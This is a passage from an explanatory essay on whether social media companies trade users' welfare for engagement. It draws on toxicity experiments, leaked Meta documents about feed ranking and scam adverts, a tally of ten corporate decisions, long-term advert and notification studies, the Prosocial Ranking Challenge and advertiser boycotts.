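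The extension used software that estimates what fraction of people would call a text rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. According to the 2025 draft, it hid anything that scored above 0.3, though ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), by one of the researchers, gives the cutoff as 0.2. The extension hid 7% of posts, comments and replies, which cut the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%.

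People in this group spent 1.3 fewer minutes per day on Facebook (9% less) and saw 2.3 fewer adverts there (27% less). On Twitter, they saw 0.5 fewer adverts (6% less). At the 2022 price of $6.72 per thousand adverts, Facebook would lose about 1.5 cents per user per day. To make up for that, its advert prices would have to rise by 37% (1 ÷ 0.73 = 1.37). The researchers had no data on whether advertisers would pay that much more to appear beside politer posts.

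Some of the lost time might be due to people having less to read, so the researchers ran a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people and showed some of them more toxic posts than others. Those people were 6.1 percentage points (18%) more likely to open the comments, even though they earned nothing extra for doing so, which suggests that toxicity makes people curious.

Curiosity is a poor measure of what people want. There was some evidence that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one. Swearing had no such effect, and people found a profane post more entertaining than a cleaner version. A company that removed all rude posts would therefore hide some that its users enjoy, along with others that they click on but would prefer not to see.

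Exposure to toxic content also made participants ruder to others. Those whose feeds hid it wrote posts and comments that were 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter, although the extension never hid anything they had written themselves. The same experiment thus found that toxic content brought in more advert views and also harmed people other than the user who viewed it.

A much larger experiment, covering 8 million people, is harder to interpret. Kalra (2025) gave some users of a TikTok-like platform in India randomly chosen posts. Their exposure to toxic posts, mainly hatred of minorities, fell by 27%, and their use of the platform fell by 35%. Personalised ranking was therefore worth a great deal to the company and came with more toxic content. But the experiment does not show that toxic posts kept people watching, because random selection also took away the music, jokes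 and cricket that each user liked. Users with random feeds shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they saw, so some of the demand came from the users themselves.

Other experiments suggest that a company can reduce hostility at little cost. In a test on Bluesky, a smaller rival to X, researchers limited the influence of extreme users on the feed. According to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026), people saw less toxic content than with an engagement-based feed, and reported enjoying the platform more after the election. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* describes a six-month test of alternative ranking algorithms and reports that polarisation can fall without engagement falling too. The research team calls the effects permanent. Six months is too short to establish that, but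 the effects did outlast the novelty of a new feed.

The studies may have found different losses in engagement partly because they removed hostile content in different ways. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts, whereas a feed that re-ranks can replace them with other posts. How much engagement a calmer feed loses probably depends on how good those replacements are. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also point out that reducing like-minded content on Facebook in 2020 had no effect on time spent, so a company can sometimes depart from the most engaging order without losing users' attention.

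It also depends on what other platforms do. People whose feeds hid toxic content spent 1.8 more minutes per day (a 22% increase) on other websites, mostly on social media such as Reddit. A company that hides such content alone may therefore lose some of its users' time to rivals. If every platform hid it at once, each might lose less, but no experiment has tested this.

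## What companies did when tests showed harm and profit in conflict

A platform company can change the feed for millions of people, while outside researchers can hide toxic posts from only a few hundred volunteers. The company's managers often see estimates of the harm and the lost revenue side by side. Their decisions are the best evidence of whether the company wants engagement itself or uses it as a poor stand-in for something else. The public knows about these decisions only through leaks, lawsuits and the companies' own announcements, which limits what a count of them can prove.

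### Facebook's rewards for comments and shares

In 2017, people were liking, commenting and sharing less on Facebook, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. Facebook responded with the "meaningful social interactions" change, which Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together*. Mark Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice, saying he expected people to spend less time on the site.

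Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes how staff chose the weights in little more than a month. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and combined the answers with results from experiments. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a "significant" comment 30. The company multiplied the points by 0.3 if the two people were strangers, so a stranger's significant comment was worth 9 points and a stranger's like 0.3. A comment needed only about five different words to count as significant, so an insult could score as highly as a message of condolence.

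The change seems to have worked commercially. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that in tests that August, people spent less time on the platform, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Metz cites a later staff note that lists revenue, and even time spent looking at the feed, among the gains. The two accounts may differ on time because one covers the whole platform and the other only the feed.

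Facebook's staff soon noticed harm. In surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. In November 2018 an analyst found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the same was true for other publishers. A Polish political party told the company that the new ranking had led it to raise the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80%. Facebook's researchers found that misinformation and violent content were far too common among reshared posts. Most of this evidence consists of complaints, survey answers and correlations, but the company's data scientists believed it and proposed remedies.

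Facebook's ranking score included a term that raised a post if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. Early tests suggested that removing the term for political and health posts reduced false content, and Facebook removed it for those posts in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other posts. She wrote afterwards that he was open to testing it, but that the company would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff" with its measure of interactions.

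Limiting the fix to two topics weakened it most in countries at risk of violence, where it may have been needed most. The software first had to recognise a post as political, and staff wrote in Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal post, that it missed many political posts there. They planned a month-long test of removing the term for all posts in most of the highest-risk countries. The test excluded the United States, and staff would judge it partly by growth measures such as how often people opened the app.

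Facebook moved faster when the new ranking hurt growth. In April 2018 staff found that it was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by the end of September the company had identified 11 countries where it would mix in more video. The first proposal to limit long reshare chains dates from April 2019, and a related fix took about a year to reach political and health posts. Facebook did not say until August 2021 that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political content. A fall in users is easier to measure than a rise in anger, which may explain some of the difference in speed, but that difference is also what one would expect from a company that sees engagement as the goal.

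Facebook replied that people will exploit any optimisation and that it employs a team to limit the damage. A spokesman added that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the ranking change.

### The "angry" reaction

Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that from 2017 Facebook's feed ranking counted each emoji reaction, including "angry", five times as much as a like. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. At the last minute that year, Facebook dropped a proposal to lower the weight of angry reactions, but it cut the weight to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were as active as before.

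The low cost makes sense in hindsight. People clicked "angry" 429 million times a week and "like" 63 billion times. Even at five points each, the angry reactions came to about 2.1 billion points, roughly 3% of the points from likes.

The fix cost the company nothing, so lost profit can't explain the delay, although fear of losing profit might. One employee attributed the delay to caution about treating some emotions differently from others. Reputation also mattered. According to Metz, staff asked the communications team whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

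Other fixes failed for technical reasons. Facebook could halve the score of a post that its software classified as harmful, which was usually enough to push the post far down the feed. The average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that a few scored as much as a billion, which was enough to keep a post at the top even after its score was halved.

### Fixes that companies diluted

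In 2020 Facebook asked users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Users were more likely to call a post bad for the world if it had reached many people. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that a team then trained software to predict which posts users would call bad for the world and moved those posts down the feed. People saw less objectionable content, but they also opened Facebook less often.

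The team wrote that the results were good except for the drop in visits, so it tried a second version that demoted more posts, but less strongly. This version left more objectionable posts in people's feeds and had no effect on how often they visited or how long they stayed. Facebook approved it. A spokesman replied that Facebook never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the company preferred the weaker version. The size of the drop in visits is not public, so outsiders can't judge how large a loss Facebook was unwilling to accept.

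In a test called Project Daisy, Instagram hid like counts, hoping to make teenagers less anxious about how many likes they got. *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), a Harvard discussion paper based on the leaked documents, gives the effect on Instagram's revenue as −1.0%, plus or minus 0.9 percentage points. The number of adverts people saw hardly changed, but they clicked on 0.9% fewer of them.

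The evidence of a benefit is mixed. Teenagers in the test cared less about likes and reported good effects on themselves and others. But Screenagers quotes a slide from a 2020 presentation to Zuckerberg in which staff reported no change in "overall well-being measures". Both findings could be right, since someone can worry less about likes without being happier overall.

In March 2020, Instagram's researchers tentatively recommended launching hidden like counts but called it a judgement call. Staff then considered blocking the launch because the feature missed commercial targets, including revenue. Instagram released it in May 2021 as an option that was off by default. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said that some people had found hidden counts helpful while others still wanted to see what was popular (Fortune, 2021). Letting people choose is a reasonable answer to that disagreement,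 but it doesn't explain why the default was the version that earned more. The company dropped the idea on Facebook, where teenagers had responded in much the same way but made up only about 5% of users. In August 2026, Meta agreed to limit like counts for children as part of a settlement with 47 states (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

TikTok's tool for limiting teenagers' time on the app, a prompt after 60 minutes of use in a day, had little effect. Average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, or 1.4%, according to internal documents quoted in Kentucky's lawsuit, which became public in 2024. By comparison, the self-set limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment cut adults' use by 16%. A TikTok project manager wrote that reducing time spent was not the goal, and the company judged the tool partly by whether press coverage improved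 public trust. TikTok said the states had picked misleading quotes and taken old documents out of context. The documents are evidence that TikTok accepted a weak tool, but not that it had tested a stronger one and rejected it.

Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, has said that the company routinely weakened proposed fixes. Associated Press' *Trial for Meta begins with states arguing its platforms preyed on vulnerability* (2026) reports his testimony that engineers had very good ideas for showing users less eating-disorder content, but that internal review reduced them to "a little pebble". Meta's lawyer responded that the states merely disagreed with how the company had made improvements. Béjar was the states' witness and gave no test results in that passage, so his account supports the pattern but does not count as another decision.

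### Scam adverts and the price of enforcement

The software that personalises adverts tends to show more scams to anyone who clicks on one, an error that can cost users their savings. In November 2025 Reuters published the first of several articles on internal Meta documents about scam adverts. The articles are collected in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In late 2024 Meta staff projected that adverts for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of Meta's revenue that year, or $16 billion. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" but declined to give a newer one.

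Staff also compared the revenue with the likely penalties, much as in the rule G > r × H. They expected fines of up to $1 billion. The scam adverts that carried the most legal risk earned $3.5 billion every six months, so the largest expected fine was less than two months of that revenue. According to the same documents, the company's leaders decided to act only when regulators were about to. Stone denied that this was Meta's policy.

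In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not allowed to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. That amount included revenue lost from honest advertisers blocked by mistake, and it was less than 4% of what the legally riskiest scam adverts were earning in six months. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

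Meta bans an advertiser only when its software is at least 95% certain of fraud. Since 2024 it has charged likely scammers who fall below that threshold more to win an advert auction. This should reduce the number of scams that reach users, but Meta earns more from each one that does. Stone said tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue. By his account, Meta accepted a small loss to reduce harm, though the method it chose recovered part of the money.

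Meta gave up a much larger improvement in China, where businesses can advertise to foreigners on its platforms. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut the share of Chinese advertising revenue that came from banned adverts from 19% to 9%. Ten percentage points of the $18.4 billion in annual sales is about $1.8 billion a year. Staff then wrote that the team had been "asked to pause" after a change of strategy and a "follow-up from Zuck". Meta disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere, including in China.

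A smaller decision from May 2025 is harder to explain by temporary staffing. Meta employees found 800 Chinese accounts that had placed $28 million of rule-breaking adverts in a month, most of it through accounts with the special protection Meta gives its partner agencies. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish those agencies, a colleague said it would not, because "the revenue impact is too high". Staff proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million, a tenth of the total. Stone said these numbers were not final and that Meta removed many dozens of accounts.

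Meta could also have checked the identity of every advertiser. Reuters (2025) reports that such checks cut scam adverts by up to 29% in tests in places where they were legally required. Many of the blocked adverts simply ran in other countries, so staff concluded that only worldwide checks would reduce fraud instead of moving it. Staff estimated that this would cost roughly $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of revenue ($7.9 billion in 2024). Meta decided not to pay for worldwide checks. It later planned to announce voluntary checks in 2025, then cancelled the announcement for reasons not stated in the documents. Stone replied that verification is "not a silver bullet" and that 70% of revenue now comes from advertisers Meta considers verified.

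This comes close to the evidence needed to tell a mistaken objective from a conflict of interest. Nobody at Meta could have thought that users wanted to be defrauded. Staff accepted that the adverts did harm, had a remedy they could introduce in any country within six weeks, and knew roughly what it would cost.

### A cancelled study and a good announcement

In 2020 Meta worked with the survey company Nielsen on a study called Project Mercury, in which people stopped using Facebook for a week. They reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves with others less. According to a filing by American school districts that became public in November 2025, Meta then ended the research and told staff that media coverage of the company had tainted the results. Some of its researchers thought the findings were valid. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the company stopped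 the study because its method was flawed.

The objection has some merit, since participants knew they had quit and may have expected to feel better. But the effect was in the same direction as in the larger academic experiments, including the one Meta helped run that same year. In the Mercury case, Meta stopped looking for evidence that might have shown a need to change the product. No one seems to have proposed a change that Meta could have rejected or weakened.

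YouTube's best-known decision was to recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, such as those promoting fake miracle cures. It announced the change in January 2019 and reported that, by the end of the year, Americans were spending 70% less time watching such videos through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to. YouTube did not say what happened to total watch time, but any loss was probably small, because borderline videos made up less than 1% of what was on the site and viewers could watch something else.

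Announcements like this deserve some suspicion. Later internal figures showed more daily users and more revenue after Facebook's ranking change. Judged only by Zuckerberg's January 2018 post, the change would have looked like a sacrifice for users' benefit.

### The tally

The table sorts ten decisions by outcome. Each is a decision about one fix, so scam adverts appear four times.

| Outcome | Decision | Reported effect on engagement or revenue | Type of source |
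|---|---|---|---|
| Harm kept because it paid | Meta declines to verify all advertisers | About $2 billion to run, and up to 4.8% of revenue | Leaked documents |
| Harm kept because it paid | Meta ends its crackdown on Chinese scam adverts | Roughly $1.8 billion a year at stake | Leaked documents |
| Fix weakened to protect a metric | Facebook limits its reshare fix mainly to political and health posts | Possible fall in interactions | Leaked documents |
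| Fix weakened to protect a metric | Facebook demotes "bad for the world" posts less strongly | Visits fell in the first test | Leaked summary |
| Fix weakened to protect a metric | Instagram makes hidden like counts optional | Revenue fell by 1% in the test | Leaked documents |
| Fix weakened to protect a metric | Meta restricts scam enforcement | Losses limited to 0.15% of revenue | Leaked documents |
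| Fix weakened to protect a metric | TikTok releases a weak time-limit tool | Use fell by 1.5 minutes a day | State lawsuit |
| Fix adopted at a cost | Meta charges likely scammers more | Revenue fell slightly | Company statement |
| Fix adopted at a cost | YouTube recommends fewer borderline videos | Effect on total watch time undisclosed | Company announcement |
| Fix that cost nothing | Facebook stops rewarding angry reactions | No change in activity | Leaked documents |

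Companies left the harm in place in two of the ten cases and weakened the fix in five, so by this count seven decisions favoured the engagement metric. They adopted the fix in the other three cases. Two of those fixes lowered engagement somewhat, and the third turned out not to.

Several of these labels are debatable. Making hidden likes optional may suit users who want to see the counts, and TikTok may never have had a stronger tool that it then weakened. The evidence for both costly fixes comes from the companies themselves, and YouTube's cost is only inferred. If all the scam decisions are counted as one case in which the company let the harm continue, companies favoured the metric in five of seven cases, which barely changes the proportion.

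The table omits decisions where the conflict was not clearly about profit. Roose and colleagues report that after the 2020 election Facebook temporarily gave more prominence to publishers it rated highly for quality. Some employees wanted to keep the change, but an executive said it was never meant to be permanent, and its effect on time spent was unclear. People familiar with the discussions also said policy executives had vetoed one tool against false news and restricted another against posts that provoke hateful comments, because both would mainly affect right-wing outlets. The executive disputed this. If those people are right, fear of a political backlash can block a fix just as lost revenue can.

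### Why the tally is not a rate

Eight of the ten decisions are Meta's, partly because Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, copied thousands of pages of the company's internal documents and gave them to Congress in 2021. She believed the company was doing harm, and journalists then chose which of the documents to publish. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin released 37 files on ranking in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, leaving out two parts of one series because they contained sensitive information. Lawyers suing a company choose the documents that help their case, and companies announce the decisions that make them look good.

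A little arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Suppose a company faces 100 conflicts between harm and profit and handles 20 of them badly. If 30% of the bad decisions become public but only 3% of the good ones, outsiders will see six bad decisions and two or three good ones. About 70% of the visible decisions will be bad, as in the table, although the true rate is 20%. In general,

visible odds = true odds × v

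where the odds are bad decisions divided by good ones, and v is how many times likelier a bad decision is to become public. The table's odds are 7 to 3. If v is 1, the true rate is 70%, and if v is 10, it is 19%. If companies publicise their good decisions so well that v is one half, the true rate is 82%. Nobody knows v.

The ten decisions are also a tiny fraction of those the companies made. At its 2015 pace of two or three changes a week, Facebook alone would have made more than 100 changes to its feed each year, and it tested others that it never launched. Most of these probably involved no serious conflict, and in other cases the company may have given up some engagement without anyone thinking it worth leaking.

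Some leaked results even suggest that ranking reduced revenue. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) discusses a test in which switching off ranking made people's experience worse but earned Facebook more money. The company kept ranking its feed, apparently giving up some revenue, but it may not have done so for users' sake. Cameron and colleagues quote an employee who wrote that usage drops immediately wherever ranking is off. A company that expects to lose users later has good reason to turn down extra revenue now.

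Written limits on acceptable losses are somewhat better evidence than individual outcomes, because they also apply to decisions that nobody leaked. Zuckerberg's condition for the reshare fix and the 0.15% allowance for scam enforcement suggest that Meta would accept only very small losses, at least in those areas. The 1% loss in the likes test was apparently too much for Meta to hide the counts by default. But these are a few limits from one company, which disputes that the 0.15% figure was binding.

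To estimate a real rate, researchers would need several companies to hand over a log of every experiment they ran in, say, three years, including those that led to no launch. Independent reviewers would identify all the tests in which a measure of harm improved while revenue or engagement fell, or the reverse, and draw a random sample of them. If the true rate were near 70%, a sample of 100 would usually give an estimate within about nine percentage points of it.

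The reviewers would need to record the size of each harm and loss, since turning down a tiny benefit that costs $1 billion is different from turning down a large one that costs $1 million. They should also follow each decision for at least two years, because Meta's crackdown in China would have looked like a success at the end of 2024, and the weight on angry reactions like a refusal at the end of 2019.

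The sample would also have to include studies that managers cancelled or never approved. Otherwise a company could improve its record by not measuring harm.

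## When users and advertisers make the company pay

A company that ignores harm when it tests a change may still lose money because of it later. Users can tire of a feed and stop opening it, and advertisers can spend elsewhere. Writers in Lawfare who have worked in and studied large platforms argue that a company that wants to last therefore has to look beyond engagement. Whether this pressure works depends on which harms people notice and whether the company is still measuring the change's effects when they react.

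### What a two-week test misses

Facebook once removed some of the ranking terms that push down poor-quality posts, but only for a random group of users. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that after one month these users were more active than other users by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active.

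Companies usually decide whether to launch a change after testing it for one or two weeks. They often judge teams over six to twelve months, by comparing users who received the team's changes with a long-run holdout group that did not. Both checks can miss a cost that takes two years to appear, and a team that removed the protections might have earned praise for it. In the interview *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024), former Meta employee Ravi Iyer says it is hard to convince colleagues that something bad for their current numbers will be good in two years.

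The delay makes sense if people decide how often to open an app based on long experience with it. A misleading headline gets a click today, but it may take dozens of disappointments before someone opens the app less often.

Several platforms have kept some users on a mostly newest-first feed for months or years. Those users consistently spent less time on the platform and were less likely to keep coming back, so these long-run tests don't show that users punish engagement ranking as a whole. Twitter started such a group in 2016, and its members saw about 38% fewer posts a day. In the 2020 election experiments, a newest-first feed cut the time users spent on Facebook by 20% and on Instagram by 10% over three months.

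These comparisons make ranking by engagement look somewhat better than it is, because the ranked feeds also included terms for quality. Still, a company that looked only at retention would have good reason to keep ranking.

### Adverts and notifications

The clearest evidence that users penalise a company after a delay comes from adverts. Google's search engineers studied *ads blindness*, in which people who see too many poor adverts become less likely to click on any. Suppose a change raises advert clicks by 10% at once, but over several months makes users 12% less likely to click. The company then gets 1.10 × 0.88 = 0.968 of its original clicks, a loss of about 3%, although a short test would have shown a gain.

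A longer test alone cannot isolate that learning, because the immediate effect of the change also varies with the season and with other updates. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, isolated it by showing the changed adverts to one of two groups, typically for about three months, and then showing both groups identical pages. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what the first group had learned.

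They also showed the changed adverts to a fresh sample of ordinary users each day, to track the learning as it happened. This sample saw the same kind of page as the long-exposed group, but only the long-exposed group had months of experience with it.

*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that people became more or less willing to click on adverts depending on the quality of those they had already seen or clicked. Google found strong long-term effects on smartphones and cut the number of adverts in its mobile search results by about half over two years. Its engineers report that this was good for both users and the business.

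Pandora, an American internet radio service, ran a much longer experiment, varying the number of adverts for almost 35 million listeners over 21 months from 2014 to 2016 (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*). Each extra advert per hour reduced listening by about 2%. The effect kept growing for more than a year, and a one-month test would have detected only a third of it. In a later Pandora experiment on more than seven million users, described in *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, listening also took more than a year to settle.

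Even the full effect on listening was small compared with the increase in adverts that caused it. The group with the most adverts heard 38% more per hour than the control group and listened 3% less in the final month, so it still heard roughly a third more adverts in total. Some annoyed listeners also brought in revenue by paying for the version without adverts. Goli and colleagues' agreement with Pandora prevented them from calculating whether extra adverts were profitable overall, but these figures suggest that users can notice a nuisance and use a product less for years without making the nuisance unprofitable.

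Facebook's users seem about as tolerant of adverts. Since 2013 the company has shown almost no adverts to a small random group of users. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024), some of whom worked at Meta, found in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that people who saw adverts spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than this group. Part of the gap may come from people leaving Facebook to look at what an advert offered. The typical user without adverts wanted $31.95 to give up Facebook for a month, and the typical user with them wanted $31.04, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

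A newer experiment, run from outside the company, reached a similar result. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, used a browser extension to hide 82% of some Facebook users' adverts. Time on the site rose by only 6%, and the effect on engagement was still small after 19 weeks. When the extension instead replaced people's adverts with ones chosen for somebody else, they eventually spent 13% less time on the site. The 13% figure is probably imprecise, because the experiment divided 1,810 desktop users among several groups, but it fits Google's finding that poor adverts do more damage than numerous ones.

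Facebook's analysts reported in 2022 that when the company sent some people far fewer notifications, those people visited less at first but eventually visited more. This is probably because each alert brings some people back, but people learn to ignore alerts when they keep getting trivial ones. According to Meta (2022), Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications without any decline in engagement by concentrating on those that would cause a visit, rather than those sent to people who would have opened the app anyway.

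### Ranking on quality and surveys

A quality score rates a post on something that doesn't depend on the viewer, such as whether it is spam or clickbait. Cunningham and colleagues based their paper on a workshop of 18 people, including staff from seven platforms. Participants generally believed that giving weight to many such scores raises long-run retention. They also reported that the posts with the highest predicted engagement are often low-quality, so a company usually has to give up some engagement before retention improves.

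Public figures for the size of this trade-off are scarce. One comes from YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos, which at first lowered watch time.

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removes some quality terms | Posts seen up about 0.4% after one month | Activity lower after two years |
| YouTube demotes tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in a holdout after three months |
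| Facebook sends fewer notifications | Fewer visits | More visits |
| Pandora plays 1% more adverts | Listening down about 0.02% in the first month | Listening down 0.07% after 21 months |

The first two rows also both involve content that tends to disappoint the person who clicks on it, such as tabloid-style videos. In Facebook's experiment, the most important terms were those against clickbait and "ad farms", which are pages that exist mainly to show adverts. The results therefore don't establish that users would also reward a company for removing, say, a false story they enjoyed.

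A company can also ask people about particular posts and train software to predict how everyone else would answer. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such predictions. But answers are rare. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, report that the Chinese video company Kuaishou shows a questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views and gets a response to fewer than 2% of those questionnaires. With less than one answer per 10,000 views, the software must predict the answer for nearly every view. At one platform in the workshop, the typical correlation between predicted and real answers was only about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect.

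In 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that survey predictions improve retention, although several platforms had seen signs of it privately. Meta has since published some. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked people how likely they were to return for more posts like the one they had just seen, and collected 63,708 answers. The answers predicted whether someone came back the next day better than likes and other engagement did, and using them in ranking raised retention in live tests.

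Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a larger test, with over 10 million users, of a system trained on how well videos matched people's interests. High survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.8%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, so the company apparently lost nothing by asking people what they liked. Meta says retention also improved but gives no figure.

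Some of this evidence comes from very short tests. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026), an industry paper on short-video ranking, reports gains in "long-term retention" from a seven-day test, which would have been too short to show most of the effect at Pandora.

The wording of the question matters even more. Asking whether a video matched someone's interests raised engagement, while demoting posts that people called "bad for the world" reduced visits to Facebook. A company that keeps only the survey questions that predict return visits will tend to discard those about harm to other people. But questions about what users value for themselves can also help reduce harm to others. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether people would find them worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

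### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Most of these results come from companies, which choose what to test and publish. But an outside team ran the six-month study that reported less polarisation without a loss of engagement. That study, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), assigned 9,386 Americans to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X. A browser extension made the changes between September 2024 and February 2025.

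Two of the alternatives promoted posts with qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats. A fourth showed people posts that contradicted political stereotypes, and a fifth added news from credible sources across the political spectrum.

| Outcome, all five alternatives combined | Change compared with normal feeds |
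|---|---|
| Affective polarisation | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Gap in warmth towards the two parties | −1.5 points on a 100-point scale |
| Time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Quality of users' experiences | −0.038 standard deviations |

The increase in time spent on X is the most surprising result. If X's ranking had already held attention as well as possible, outsiders with a browser extension could not have increased that time while making people slightly less hostile. X may therefore have been able to reduce harm without reducing the time people spent there. Facebook apparently could not, at least with these methods, so the study's claim that polarisation can fall without sacrificing engagement is better supported for the three platforms combined than for each one separately.

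The drop in polarisation is small. It was also one of ten main outcomes, and across ten tests chance alone fairly often produces a result this significant. But the estimated effects of all five alternatives were in the same direction, and the change in warmth was close to the 2.1 points that Piccardi and colleagues found on X. The extension couldn't alter feeds on phones, where most people use social media, so the study may understate the effect of a full change.

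Users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly because of the feeds that added news or challenged stereotypes. Adding news was also among the most effective ways to reduce polarisation, so a company that did it might benefit the public but slightly displease its users. The feed that promoted constructive posts and demoted outrage reduced polarisation about as well without a significant drop in users' ratings, which makes it a better candidate for a company that needs its users' approval.

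### When advertisers leave

Advertisers have more money at stake than any single user, but an auction limits their power. In the earlier example, a shoe shop's bid was worth 2 cents and a bank's 1.5 cents. If the shop leaves in protest, the bank takes the slot and the platform loses at most half a cent. The bank also gets a bargain, which gives other advertisers a reason to stay.

In 2020, American civil rights groups asked companies to stop advertising on Facebook for the month of July, in protest at its handling of hate speech. More than 1,000 businesses joined, most of them for a month. Facebook told investors that its advertising revenue grew at about 10% a year in the first three weeks of July, the same rate as in the previous quarter. Growth for the whole July to September quarter was 22%. Online shopping was booming during the pandemic, so revenue might have grown faster without the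 boycott, but any loss was too small to show in the totals.

Facebook's 100 largest advertisers supplied only 16% of its revenue that spring. Even if all of them had left for a month and nobody had bought their slots, the company would have lost about 5% of a quarter's revenue. It responded to the boycott with stricter rules on hateful adverts, labels on some posts by politicians and an outside audit. None of these changed how the feed weighed engagement. Facebook did stop rewarding angry reactions that September, but no public evidence connects that decision to the boycott.

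Advertisers did far more damage to Twitter after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. Many large brands paused their spending within weeks, and in July 2023 Musk said advertising revenue had fallen by about half. Twitter had earned roughly $4.5 billion from adverts in 2021, so it was losing more than $2 billion a year. Apple, Disney, IBM and others stopped advertising there in November 2023, after Musk endorsed an antisemitic post and a campaign group found adverts beside pro-Nazi material.

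Twitter depended much more than Facebook on big brands, which care about their image and can easily advertise elsewhere. But the brands were reacting to Musk's conduct, his cuts to moderation staff and the company's general disorder, so their departure is weak evidence of whether advertisers would punish a harmful ranking formula. Musk also showed that an owner can take enormous losses without giving in. He publicly told departing advertisers to stay away, and X later sued some of them.

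There is no sign that the losses led X to promote inflammatory posts less. In the summer of 2023, when revenue was down by half, Gauthier and colleagues found its algorithm promoting political activists over news organisations. X did give advertisers more control over what appears near their adverts. That protects the advertiser's reputation, but an inflammatory post can still reach just as many people.

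### Which harms come back

Users punish the company for clickbait, pointless notifications and irrelevant adverts because the people harmed decide whether to come back, and they can usually tell what went wrong. The share of these harms that returns to the company may be substantial if it measures for long enough.

Compulsive use is different, because the company counts someone who opens an app more often than they would like as a loyal user. A longer holdout could make the problem worse. Allcott and colleagues found that using an app today makes people use it more later, so a change that strengthens the habit may look better after a year than after a week. The company would get a warning only if people quit altogether, as they do in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

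A company also cannot assume that people who dislike a feature will switch it off. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to choose to, but 35% left them hidden when Meta hid them by default. Many people seem to accept whichever version they are given, so not changing a setting is poor evidence that they are content with it.

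Users have even less reason to leave when a feed harms other people. A person may enjoy a feed that makes them unfair to their neighbours, and neighbours who don't use it can't protest by closing an account. Advertisers can pass some of the neighbours' anger on to the company, because they want to sell to the neighbours too. But advertisers tend to react to problems that a screenshot can show, such as a brand's advert beside a swastika, more than to gradual ones, such as a decline in the quality of local news.

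## What competition between platforms does

Users can punish a platform for a bad feed only if they have something better to do with their time, so the share of a harm that comes back to the company should depend partly on its rivals. One view is that harmful feeds persist because a few dominant platforms face no real competition. The opposing view is that companies make their feeds more harmful because they compete so hard for attention.

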